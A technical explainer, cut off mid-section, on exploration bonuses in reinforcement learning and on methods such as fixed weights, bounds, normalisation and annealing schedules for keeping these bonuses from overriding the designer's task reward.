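# Keeping intrinsic rewards subordinate to the task in reinforcement learning

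## What intrinsic rewards are and how they compete with the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer rewards the behaviour they want, such as scoring points in a game or reaching the exit of a maze. This is called the extrinsic reward, or task reward. Many systems add an intrinsic reward, or bonus, which the agent generates for itself when it meets something new, fails to predict what happens next, learns, or influences its surroundings. The bonus is meant to make the agent explore so that it finds the task reward. But training pushes the agent to maximise the sum of the two rewards, regardless of how much of it comes from the task.

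### Policies, returns and sparse rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state (a position in a maze, say), takes an action and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. Later rewards count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ. The return is the discounted sum of all the rewards, and learning is a search for the policy π with the highest expected return:

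J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the world. An episode is one run from start to finish.

An untrained agent acts roughly at random and starts to learn when one of its actions earns a reward. This happens quickly in a game where the score changes every few seconds, but it may never happen if the reward requires a long, specific sequence of actions. With four possible actions and a single correct sequence of ten, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. The standard hard case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart even with the best play. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every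 few million.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a 3D maze of nine rooms that gave a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start and no other reward. An agent trained on the task reward alone never reached the goal in any trial, so the algorithm had no success to learn from. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Removing the bonus is therefore a poor way to solve the problems it causes, at least on tasks like this one.

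### Four kinds of bonus

The oldest idea is to count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus is

b = 1/√N(s)

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth pays a half and the hundredth a tenth. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) credits this form to work by Strehl and Littman in 2008. The square root matters. A bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N produces too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal learning, a result of Kolter and Ng that *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) takes up. That paper also deals with the obvious practical difficulty, which is that an agent looking at images almost never sees the same one twice. It replaces the count with a pseudo-count, inferred from how much a probability model of the agent's observations shifts when it sees an observation once more.

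A second family pays for prediction error. The agent trains a model f to predict the next state s′ from the current state and action, and receives the size of the mistake:

b = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a bonus of this type in 1991. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026), he proposed in a second paper that year to reward improvement in the prediction instead. In its simplest form, this improvement is the drop in error after one training update.

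Random network distillation (RND), the method of the first Burda paper, gives the agent a bonus based on its error in an artificial prediction problem. A target neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor network trains on the agent's own experience to reproduce them. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs, which is larger for less familiar observations. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing predicted, a model too limited to represent it, and an optimiser that fails to find the best fit. Only the first signals novelty. RND removes the randomness and the model limitation because the target is a fixed function that the predictor could in principle copy. On Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same learning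 algorithm with no bonus.

Information gain pays for learning itself. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ of its model of the world, and the bonus is the distance by which a new observation moves that distribution:

b = KL( p(θ | history, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | history) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. An agent rewarded by this measure for how much its beliefs change gets no reward from tossing a coin whose bias it already knows, however random the tosses are. The divergence is hard to compute, so *VIME* (2016) approximates it with a neural network that holds a distribution over its own weights. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still describe such methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images.

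Empowerment is a different sort of quantity. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's next n actions could carry about the state it will observe afterwards:

b(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(a₁…aₙ ; sₙ | s)

I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. The agent's empowerment is log 2, or about 0.69, because it has two distinguishable options. Choosing uniformly among the 100 actions would give mutual information of only about 0.05. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that empowerment measures potential influence, so the agent need not use its options.

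The four intrinsic rewards differ in whether they shrink as the agent explores. A count bonus falls with every visit to a state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that information gain goes to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its world works. Prediction error shrinks only if the world is predictable. Empowerment need not shrink, because a state with many options is just as empowering on the thousandth visit as on the first.

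### The mixed objective

The usual way to use a bonus is to multiply it by a weight λ and add it to the task reward. The agent then maximises the mixed objective,

J_mix(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ + λbₜ) ] = J_task(π) + λ J_bonus(π)

where J_task is the task return and J_bonus the discounted sum of bonuses. The designer judges the result by J_task alone. As Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, point out, the policy that maximises the sum need not maximise the task return. The split into two terms shows when it will not. Suppose policy A is worse at the task than policy B. A still wins under the mixed objective if λ times its advantage in bonus exceeds its deficit in task return. The weight and the size of the bonus matter only through their product, which is why a "small" weight means little until one knows how much bonus is on offer and for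 how long.

A bonus that fades leaves no such gap in the end, but it can still harm learning before then. Chen and colleagues describe a map with task rewards along the top and an empty corridor along the bottom. Every location is novel at the start, so the agent collects a steady bonus by walking down the corridor, and it can settle there and miss task rewards that are easy to find. An agent with no bonus does better in that map. Although nothing in the map is random or permanently interesting, the bonus still leads the agent to learn the wrong behavior first.

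### The noisy television and the dancing agent

The best-known failure is the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the bonus is the negative log-probability that the agent's model gave to what it then saw. Even with a perfect model, the expected bonus for a random event equals the event's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If pressing a button switches a television to one of 32 channels at random, each press gives a bonus of log 32, about 3.5, and further learning cannot reduce it.

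Burda and colleagues had not seen this problem in their game experiments, so they created it by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. This is narrower evidence than the problem's reputation suggests, because the researchers set up the problem deliberately and some agents overcame it. But it does show that a task the bonus had made solvable became much harder when the agent could also earn the bonus by changing channels.

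Less artificial cases have appeared since. Burda and colleagues compared RND with an ordinary prediction-error bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and found that the agent with the ordinary bonus walked back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room cannot predict which side it will be on next, and the prediction error there never goes away. The agent with the ordinary bonus averaged 400 points, well below the 2,497 averaged by an agent with no bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a programmer who had the same problem while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the noise came from animated bushes.

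RND is more resistant, though not immune. Hou and colleagues took MountainCar, a simple simulated driving problem, removed its usual rewards and added an action that freezes the car and replaces the agent's observation with random numbers. They then measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each method visited, over five runs:

| Bonus | Coverage without the noise action | Coverage with it |
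|---|---|---|
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Learning progress (their method) | 76.5% | 67.0% |

RND's target is deterministic, but a stream of random observations keeps giving the predictor new inputs, which probably keeps the bonus high. This is consistent with *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026), which proves that count, prediction-error and empowerment bonuses can all have optimal policies that choose uninformative behaviour.

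Once the RND agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often spent its time near things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach and stay in, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep producing a bonus. The bonus return in these experiments also continued past "game over", which may have contributed because the agent lost less future bonus by dying than it otherwise would have. They describe the behaviour only qualitatively, with no count of how often the agent danced or died. This failure differs from the noisy television because the agent had already taken the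 points it could get, so the score alone would hardly reveal a problem.

### The screen example

A small problem makes the competition exact. An agent can do a task that takes ten steps, pays 1 on completion and ends the episode. Or it can watch a random screen, which pays a bonus of 1 at every step for ever. The task earns no bonus and the screen earns no task reward. The discount factor is 0.9. Under the mixed objective the two plans are worth

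task: 0.9¹⁰ × 1 ≈ 0.349

screen: λ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = λ/(1 − 0.9) = 10λ

so the screen wins once λ exceeds about 0.035. A bonus of three and a half per cent of the prize, paid at every step, is enough to beat the prize.

An agent that watches the screen for k steps and then does the task gets (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × 10λ + 0.9ᵏ × 0.349, a weighted average of the returns from the two plans, which cannot exceed the better one. As λ crosses the threshold, the best policy therefore switches abruptly from earning the full task return to earning none of it. A more patient agent switches at a lower λ here. At a discount factor of 0.99, the task's return rises to 0.904 but the screen's rises to 100λ, so the threshold drops to about 0.009. The threshold also depends on the episode ending when the task is done. If the agent could finish the task and then go back to the screen for good, watching from the start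 would not be the better plan until λ reached about 0.05, because doing the task would only postpone the watching.

This result depends mainly on the assumption that the bonus never fades. Suppose instead that a count bonus treats the screen as one state, so that the nth look earns 1/√n, and that λ is 0.1, nearly three times the old threshold. Delaying the task by one step loses a tenth of 0.349, so watching is worthwhile only while 0.1/√n is above 0.035. The agent therefore watches eight times and then does the task, for a task return of 0.150 in that episode. In later episodes the screen is already familiar, so the agent goes straight to the task. A permanent bonus at this λ would keep the agent from ever doing the task.

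### What "subordinate" can mean

Keeping the bonus subordinate to the task can mean at least three things, and a method that achieves one may not achieve the others.

Keeping the bonus subordinate can mean that the policy that is best at the end of training is also best for the task reward alone, whatever the bonus does during training. In the screen example, any λ below 0.035 achieves this. Switching the bonus off before training finishes also achieves it, provided the agent still learns the task afterwards.

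A weaker requirement is that the agent lose no more than a set amount of task return. Suppose the designer will accept a loss of 0.05. An agent that always looks at the screen once and then does the task earns 0.9¹¹, about 0.314. This is 0.035 less than the best policy for the task earns, which is within the limit. A second look would increase the loss to 0.066 and exceed the limit.

The remaining sense concerns how the agent behaves while it learns. An agent may break equipment or enter places it should have avoided during training, yet finish with a flawless policy that shows no trace of this. This matters little in a game, where a dead character starts again, but on a physical robot, dancing with skulls would be a serious matter even if the final score were perfect. An agent can also stay within every limit on harm and still be useless, as it would be if it sat in front of the screen forever.

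A limit of this sort, on lost return or on harm, is either met or broken, whereas a learning algorithm maximizes a single number. A multiplier connects the two by adding the limit to that number as a weighted term. In the screen example with λ = 0.1, watching is worth 1 and the task 0.349. If the designer requires a task return of at least 0.30, the algorithm adds μ × (J_task − 0.30) to the mixed objective, with the multiplier μ starting at zero. After each round of training, it raises μ in proportion to any shortfall, or lowers it, never below zero, if the return exceeds 0.30. At first the agent watches the screen and earns no task return, so μ rises. Leaving out the −0.30μ that both options share, doing the task scores (1 + μ) × 0.349 and watching scores 1, so the agent switches to the task once μ passes about 1.87. The bonus's weight relative to the task reward is then 0.1/2.87, or 0.035,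 which is the threshold found above, and the designer did not have to work it out in advance. The EIPO method of Chen and colleagues uses a multiplier like this to balance task and bonus. Caron and colleagues interpret the ordinary weight λ in a similar way, as the multiplier on a required minimum of exploration. In each case the multiplier changes only in response to results. In the screen example, the agent therefore broke the limit until μ reached 1.87, which is tolerable when the harm is lost points but much less so when it is broken equipment.

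## Choosing a fixed weight for the bonus

The simplest way to keep the bonus subordinate to the task reward is to choose a small weight λ before training and keep it fixed. One unit of bonus is then worth λ units of task reward throughout training. If the designer also knows how large the bonus can get, they can bound how much task return the agent can lose by pursuing the bonus.

### The bound

Suppose the bonus at every step lies between 0 and B. Its discounted sum then lies between 0 and B(1 + γ + γ² + …) = B/(1 − γ). Let π* be the policy with the highest task return and π_λ the policy that is best for the mixed objective. By definition π_λ does at least as well as π* on the mixed objective:

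J_task(π_λ) + λJ_bonus(π_λ) ≥ J_task(π*) + λJ_bonus(π*)

Rearranging gives

J_task(π*) − J_task(π_λ) ≤ λ( J_bonus(π_λ) − J_bonus(π*) ) ≤ λB/(1 − γ)

The left-hand side is the task return lost to the bonus. The last step holds because two numbers between 0 and B/(1 − γ) cannot differ by more than B/(1 − γ). *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) contains a proposition of this kind for a constant, bounded bonus. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a similar result for an agent with A actions and H steps that pays a penalty for departing from uniformly random behaviour. The agent loses at most λH log A in task return, where log A corresponds to B and H to 1/(1 − γ).

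In the screen example, B is 1 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 10λ. At λ = 0.1, the bound is 1, while the actual loss is 0.349, the entire task return. At λ = 0.03, the bound is 0.3, but the agent loses nothing because the task still yields a higher total return than the screen. The bound is loose in both cases. Just above the threshold of λ = 0.0349, however, the bound and the loss are both 0.349, so no tighter guarantee is possible from λ, B and γ alone.

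The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 with B = 1, the designer needs a λ of at most 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005 respectively. The total from a bonus given at every step grows as the agent looks further ahead, while a single task reward of 1 is never worth more than 1. If the task also gave a reward at every step, its return would grow at the same rate as the bound, and the bound would remain a constant fraction of the return. The guarantee is therefore weakest for tasks with sparse rewards, where designers most want a bonus.

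*Intrinsic Rewards from Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a case of this arithmetic. In the small game Ordeal, the player fetches a sword from one cave for one point, then kills a duck in another cave for a second point, which ends the episode. An agent with an RND bonus earned about 0.005 in bonus per step, or 2.5 over the maximum of 500 steps, which is more than the 2 points the game offers. The agent never learned to win and kept its episodes going as long as possible. The researchers suspect the bonus was the reason, although they had scaled it down before the final runs.

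A reward can also satisfy the bound and still hurt learning, because the bound concerns the best policy, which training may not find. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) showed this with a deliberately distracting reward. In its MysteryPath task, the agent must discover an invisible path to a goal, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. The reward for success is 1. The distracting reward was about 0.0008 each time the agent re-entered a familiar tile, and its total could not exceed 0.156 at the discount factor of 0.995. The best policy still goes to the goal, but success rates for five agents with different memory networks fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07.

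### Normalisation, clipping and separate value estimates

For many bonuses, B is not known in advance. RND's bonus, for example, varies in size between games and during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divided it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus return, so that a given weight would have roughly the same effect across games and throughout training. *Adventurer* (2025) also re-centres the bonus. It subtracts the bonus's running average, adds the task reward's running average, and divides by the bonus's running standard deviation.

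Normalising the bonus seems necessary. In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested eight bonuses with no normalisation, with division by a running standard deviation, and with rescaling by the minimum and maximum. Without normalisation, almost all the agents failed to explore. On Super Mario Bros., rescaling by the minimum and maximum was more robust than the usual division by a running standard deviation.

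Normalisation can also undo some of the protection that a fading bonus provides. If every bonus shrinks to a hundredth of its former size, so does the standard deviation, and once the running estimate has caught up, the normalised bonuses are as large as before. In the screen example, a count bonus let the agent return to the task because the bonus from the screen gradually faded. Dividing by an estimate that closely follows recent bonuses would restore some of that bonus, while an estimate averaged over all of training would preserve more of the fading.

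*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (2019) rescales the task reward instead, multiplying it by 3b/(1 − γ), where b is the bonus per step. The researchers set the 3 by hand to allow for the distance to the goal, and 1/(1 − γ) is the same horizon factor as in the bound. This scaling makes the two returns comparable, whereas most methods compare single rewards. The researchers found that it worked better than either scaling the bonus by a constant or dividing it by its standard deviation. In the screen example, it would turn the prize of 1 into 30 against a bonus of 1 per step. The task would then be worth 10.46, slightly more than the screen's 10. If the task took eleven steps, however, it would be worth 9.41, less than the screen.

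Clipping replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Burda and colleagues clipped task rewards to between −1 and 1 and left the bonus unclipped. Clipping task rewards makes λ more comparable between games with different scoring systems, but a prize of 1,000 points then counts the same as a prize of 1. Clipping the bonus would supply the B that the bound needs. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues tried this with RND in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) and got worse results, perhaps because the newest states earn the largest bonuses and clipping reduces those bonuses to the same value.

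Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the return still to come from each state. RND learns one for the task reward and one for the bonus, then adds them. If both use the same discount factor, the sum is the value of the mixed objective, so learning them separately may help the agent learn but does not change which policy is best. The evidence that it helps is mixed. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that a single estimate did slightly better than separate ones when both returns stopped at the end of an episode. Yuan and colleagues found that separate estimates did better in Procgen-Maze, both on one fixed maze and on a set of 200.

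Separate estimates do allow a different discount factor for each reward. Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for the task and 0.99 for the bonus, with weights of 2 and 1. The bound then depends on the bonus's discount factor, so it is a tenth of what it would be at 0.999. Raising the task's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but then raising the bonus's to 0.999 as well lowered it. A longer horizon for the bonus had not hurt when the agent had no task reward. One possible explanation is that a bonus with a longer horizon competes more with the task reward.

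In the screen example, unequal discount factors can make the agent keep putting off the task even when starting it at once would give a higher return than watching for ever. With 0.99 for the task and 0.9 for the bonus, watching for ever beats starting at once only if λ exceeds about 0.09, ten times the threshold with 0.99 for both. But delaying the task by one step reduces the task return by only 0.009. If λ is between 0.009 and 0.09, the agent does better by watching for one more step before it starts, and the same calculation applies again at the next step.

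### How sensitive results are to the weight

Ali Taïga and colleagues ran the best-known early comparison of bonuses on Atari games. They added each of several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, trained every agent for 200 million frames, and tuned the weights only on Montezuma's Revenge. The best weight was 0.0001 for RND and 0.005 for ICM, which rewards prediction error in learned features. For two versions of the pseudo-count bonus, the best weights were 0.0005 and 0.1. These versions compute the bonus from pseudo-counts with the same formula but derive the counts from different probability models, and their best weights differed by a factor of 200.

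The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but on the other hard exploration games, Ali Taïga and colleagues found no visible difference between the bonuses and ε-greedy exploration, which occasionally takes a random action. On a set of mostly easy games, the pseudo-count agents did worse than ε-greedy on every game but Seaquest, while RND and ICM only matched it. Nobody retuned the weights for these games, so it is unclear whether the weights were badly chosen or the bonuses were unsuitable. The benchmark also left out RND's separate value estimates.

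A similar practice is common in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, chose their weights on one easy task and reused them on four others. The weight was 0.005 for counts and 0.05 for RND. The count bonus solved only the two easiest tasks, and RND solved three of the five. But when they reduced the bonus for states the agent had already visited in the same episode, both methods solved all five tasks with the same weights. At least some of the failures were therefore due more to the form of the bonus than to its weight. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, later reused some of these weights.

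Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a newer sweep on MysteryPath with E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. The success rates for three kinds of memory network were:

| Weight λ | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.175 | 0.300 | 0.225 |
| 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 0.03 | 0.133 | 0.475 | 0.292 |

For RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, a larger weight was better up to 0.03, the best value the researchers found. When they raised it to 0.1, about three times as large, for the two most responsive networks, learning collapsed completely. That test used one run per network and stopped after 5 million steps, but ten runs at 0.03 had averaged a success rate of over 0.2 by then.

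They then used 0.03 throughout, without a separate sweep for their other tasks or for NovelD, a bonus for moving into less familiar states. The two bonuses differed in strength at this weight. In a version of MysteryPath with a penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step, the E3B bonus per step was about 2.6 times the penalty, and the NovelD bonus was about 0.3 times. At that rate, E3B would add up to 2.6 over a full episode of 128 steps, compared with a reward of 1 for success, so the bound offers no useful guarantee. Both bonuses still raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate, from zero to 0.58 with E3B and 0.59 with NovelD. A weight small enough to satisfy the bound may therefore be much smaller than the one that works best.

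### Why a weight does not transfer

The threshold in the screen example shows what a good weight depends on. If the task takes n steps and pays R, and the screen pays b per step, the screen wins once λ exceeds

(1 − γ)γⁿR / b

Doubling the length of the task to 20 steps lowers the threshold from 0.035 to 0.012. Multiplying the prize by ten raises the threshold tenfold, as does dividing the screen's bonus by ten. Normalising the bonus can at best account for b, so the designer still has to allow for the prize, the distance to it and the horizon. Differences in b alone can be enormous. Malegaonkar and colleagues list published E3B weights of 1 on one benchmark and 0.000003 on another, though only the first is applied to a normalised bonus.

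The formula gives only an upper limit on the weight, which must also be large enough to make the agent explore. How much exploration is enough varies by task. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a larger bonus helped in River Swim, where exploration is hard, but did harm in Puddle World and Mountain Car, which need less exploration. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026), weights of 3, 10 and 30 all helped an agent in a maze, but on a task with a cube, a weight of 10 worked best and 3 barely helped. With language models, *Guided-RLVR* (2026) got its best results on mathematics problems at a weight of 0.01, and accuracy was generally lower and less stable at 0.1 and 1.

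Even in the same environment, changing the task reward can turn a good weight into a bad one. On MysteryPath with a reward only for success, E3B with a weight of 0.03 raised RetNet's success rate from 0.16 to 0.56. When Malegaonkar and colleagues also rewarded each step of progress along the path, RetNet reached 0.75 without the bonus and only 0.61 with it. The best weight can also depend on the learning algorithm. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), the best weight on the game Crafter was 0.005 for one algorithm and 0.001 for another, though both did best at 0.0025 on MiniGrid. Each of these values is based on a single training run.

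Adding new actions can also make a bonus harmful. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an automated search over four generic drives found an intrinsic reward that helped on the training tasks and on one new task. When the researchers added a reset action that had not been available during the search, learning collapsed and the agent did worse than one with no bonus. They tested the whole reward formula, but a fixed weight has the same weakness because the designer can only check it against the sources of bonus that exist when choosing it.

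## Reducing the bonus over the course of training

A fixed bonus weight λ has to be large enough to make an inexperienced agent explore and small enough to leave a trained agent's behaviour unchanged. Reducing the bonus during training lets the agent explore under a large bonus first and refine its behaviour under a small one later. Some bonuses, such as count bonuses, shrink by themselves as the agent gains experience, even if λ stays the same. For other bonuses, the designer can lower λ on a schedule, which is called annealing. A count bonus shrinks only in states the agent has visited, whereas annealing also lowers the bonus in states it has never reached.

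### Bonuses that shrink by themselves

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, puts counts, RND and the prediction-error bonus ICM in one group, as novelty bonuses that decay with familiarity. For prediction error this holds only in a predictable world. Suppose the agent predicts the next state as f, while the true next state varies around a mean m with variance σ². The expected squared error is then

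E‖f − s′‖² = ‖f − m‖² + σ²

Training moves f towards m, which removes the first term. The second term is the randomness of the world, which more data does not reduce.

Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the irreducible part. Caron and colleagues use the gain that the agent can expect from an action before taking it:

EIG(s, a) = H[ p(s′ | s, a) ] − E[ H[ p(s′ | s, a, θ) ] ]

H is entropy, and E is the average over the agent's beliefs about θ, the parameters of its world. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state. The second is the uncertainty that would remain on average if it knew θ. Once the agent knows that the television switches at random among 32 equally likely channels, both terms equal log 32 and the expected gain is zero. While it is still estimating the frequencies, the nth press gives an expected gain of roughly 31/(2n), or about 0.016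 at the thousandth press. A bonus for surprise is still about 3.5 at that point.

Caron and colleagues also approximate the information gain by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. They illustrate how this differs from total uncertainty on a curve-fitting problem with a very noisy middle region and plenty of data there. Total uncertainty peaked in that region, while the estimated information gain stayed low.

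As the information gain fades, they prove, the value of a policy under the mixed reward converges to its value under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics, and that these dynamics stay the same. Convergence can also be slow. For one class of smooth worlds, they derive a rate of

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d the number of inputs to the model and α a measure of smoothness. At this rate, cutting the bonus to a tenth takes 10^(2 + d/α) times as much data. With α = 2, that is 10,000 times as much for four inputs and a trillion times as much for twenty. The rate describes data that the agent gathers without aiming for uncertain regions, and deliberate exploration may do better. Still, a proof that the bonus eventually vanishes does not tell a designer how large it will be when training stops.

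A bonus can decay within each episode without fading over the course of training. *TIRE* (Hosu, Rebedea and Trăușan-Matu, 2026) rewards the first visit to a state in each episode with 0.1 × e^(−τ/500), where τ is the number of steps since the episode began, so the agent earns more for reaching new states quickly. But the record of visited states is reset every episode, so a state first reached at step 100 earns 0.082 in the millionth episode, just as it did in the first. The paper suggests annealing the bonus's weight, but reports using a value of 0.5.

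### Schedules for the weight

The usual schedules are linear, exponential and stepwise:

linear: λ(t) = λ₀ × max(0, 1 − t/T)

exponential: λ(t) = λ₀ × e^(−kt)

stepwise: λ(t) = λ₀ × c^⌊t/m⌋

Here t counts training steps or episodes, and λ₀ is the starting weight. The linear schedule reaches zero at time T. The exponential schedule falls at a constant relative rate k, so it halves every 0.693/k steps. The stepwise schedule multiplies the weight by c, a number between 0 and 1, after every m steps; the brackets mean rounding down. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) gives the exponential form for a bonus that rewards an agent for visiting states like those in an expert's demonstrations. Designers also use schedules when training language models, as a later section describes.

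In the screen example, suppose λ starts at 0.1 and halves smoothly every 1,000 episodes. The task becomes the better plan once λ falls below 0.0349, which happens after

1,000 × log₂(0.1/0.0349) ≈ 1,520 episodes

A stepwise schedule that halves the weight at the end of every thousandth episode keeps it at 0.05 until episode 2,000, so the change comes then. The table gives the episode at which the task becomes preferable under each schedule, and what happens if the starting weight is ten times too high or the agent is more patient:

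| Schedule | λ₀ = 0.1, γ = 0.9 | λ₀ = 1, γ = 0.9 | λ₀ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, halving every 1,000 episodes | 1,520 | 4,842 | 3,467 |
| Stepwise, halving every 1,000 episodes | 2,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Linear, reaching zero at episode 5,000 | 3,257 | 4,826 | 4,548 |

With a fixed weight, every one of these agents would prefer the screen forever. Reducing the weight on a schedule eventually makes the task the better plan, even if the initial weight is too high and the designer does not know the threshold. However, this can take most of the training. If the run ends at episode 5,000, the linear schedule that starts at 1 leaves only 174 episodes in which the task is the better plan.

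The exponential schedule never reaches zero, but this matters little if training is long enough, because the bound on lost task return falls in proportion to λ. In the screen example, the bound is below 0.001 after 10,000 episodes.

Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) uses a linear schedule but applies the weight at a different point. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, designed it for advice, meaning extra rewards from a person or another program that may be helpful or misleading. Adding such rewards to the task reward would mix them into the agent's value estimates. PIES instead learns one estimate from the task reward and another from the advice, and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. The agent picks the action with the highest

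Q_task(s, a) + ξ Q_advice(s, a)

where each Q is the estimated return from taking action a in state s. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent acts on an estimate that never contained the advice. That estimate may still need correcting, because the learning algorithm in these experiments, Sarsa, estimates the value of what the agent currently does, and until then the agent was partly following the advice.

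Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, apply PIES to exploration bonuses by multiplying the bonus return by the falling weight. They add that the weight should ideally reach zero early enough for the agent to find the best policy in the remaining training. In their tests on Montezuma's Revenge, which a later section describes, PIES did not beat plain RND.

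### What reaching zero guarantees

When λ is zero, the mixed objective is the task return, so the two have the same best policy. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation* about the entropy bonus, a common reward for choosing actions at random, whose weight has to go to zero if training is to end on the original objective. But the agent may still not find the best policy for that objective, because it enters the last phase of training with habits it has already learned.

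The screen example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the agent has four actions, one of which is watching, and any wrong move sends it back to the start of the task. An agent that acts at random completes the ten steps about once in a million attempts. After a long period under a high λ, the agent watches by default and acts at random only one time in ten. Its chance of making each correct move is then 0.025, and its chance of making ten in a row is about one in 10¹⁶. Lowering λ to zero makes completing the task more rewarding than watching, but the agent is now far less likely to complete it by chance than it was before training. Some algorithms would slowly unlearn the habit as the estimated value of watching fell. An algorithm that changes the policy only when some actions earn more than others would leave the habit in place, since watching and failed attempts now both earn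 nothing.

Old bonuses can also remain in stored data. Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. One version of TIRE stores the mixed reward in a buffer of a million steps. If the designer lowered λ, the older, larger bonuses would keep influencing the agent until they dropped out of the buffer. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in a method that adds shrinking random noise to the reward. The method stores the noise separately from the task reward and scales the noise to its current size each time a step is reused.

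### How much the speed of decay matters

Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a 2 × 2 grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Good advice gave a bonus of 1 for each move towards the goal, and bad advice gave the same bonus for each move away from it. The agent found the best route in both cases. Of the values of C tested (5, 10, 20 and 50), the best was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so good advice worked best when its influence lasted ten times as long. Good advice helped only a little, because the task was easy without it. It gave a clearer improvement on two larger problems, a 20 × 20 grid and a simulated pole balanced on a cart, where the best values of C were 100 and 200 respectively.

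*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the schedule in PIES is hard to choose in advance, because the right speed depends on whether the advice is good. A fixed schedule can waste experience on bad advice and can end too soon when the advice is good. An exploration bonus has the same problem, because the designer rarely knows how long the agent will need it.

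Ma and colleagues provide a broader test of decay speed. Their random reward perturbation adds a random number to the task reward at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation falls linearly:

σ(t) = max(0, σ_max − (σ_max − σ_min) t/T)

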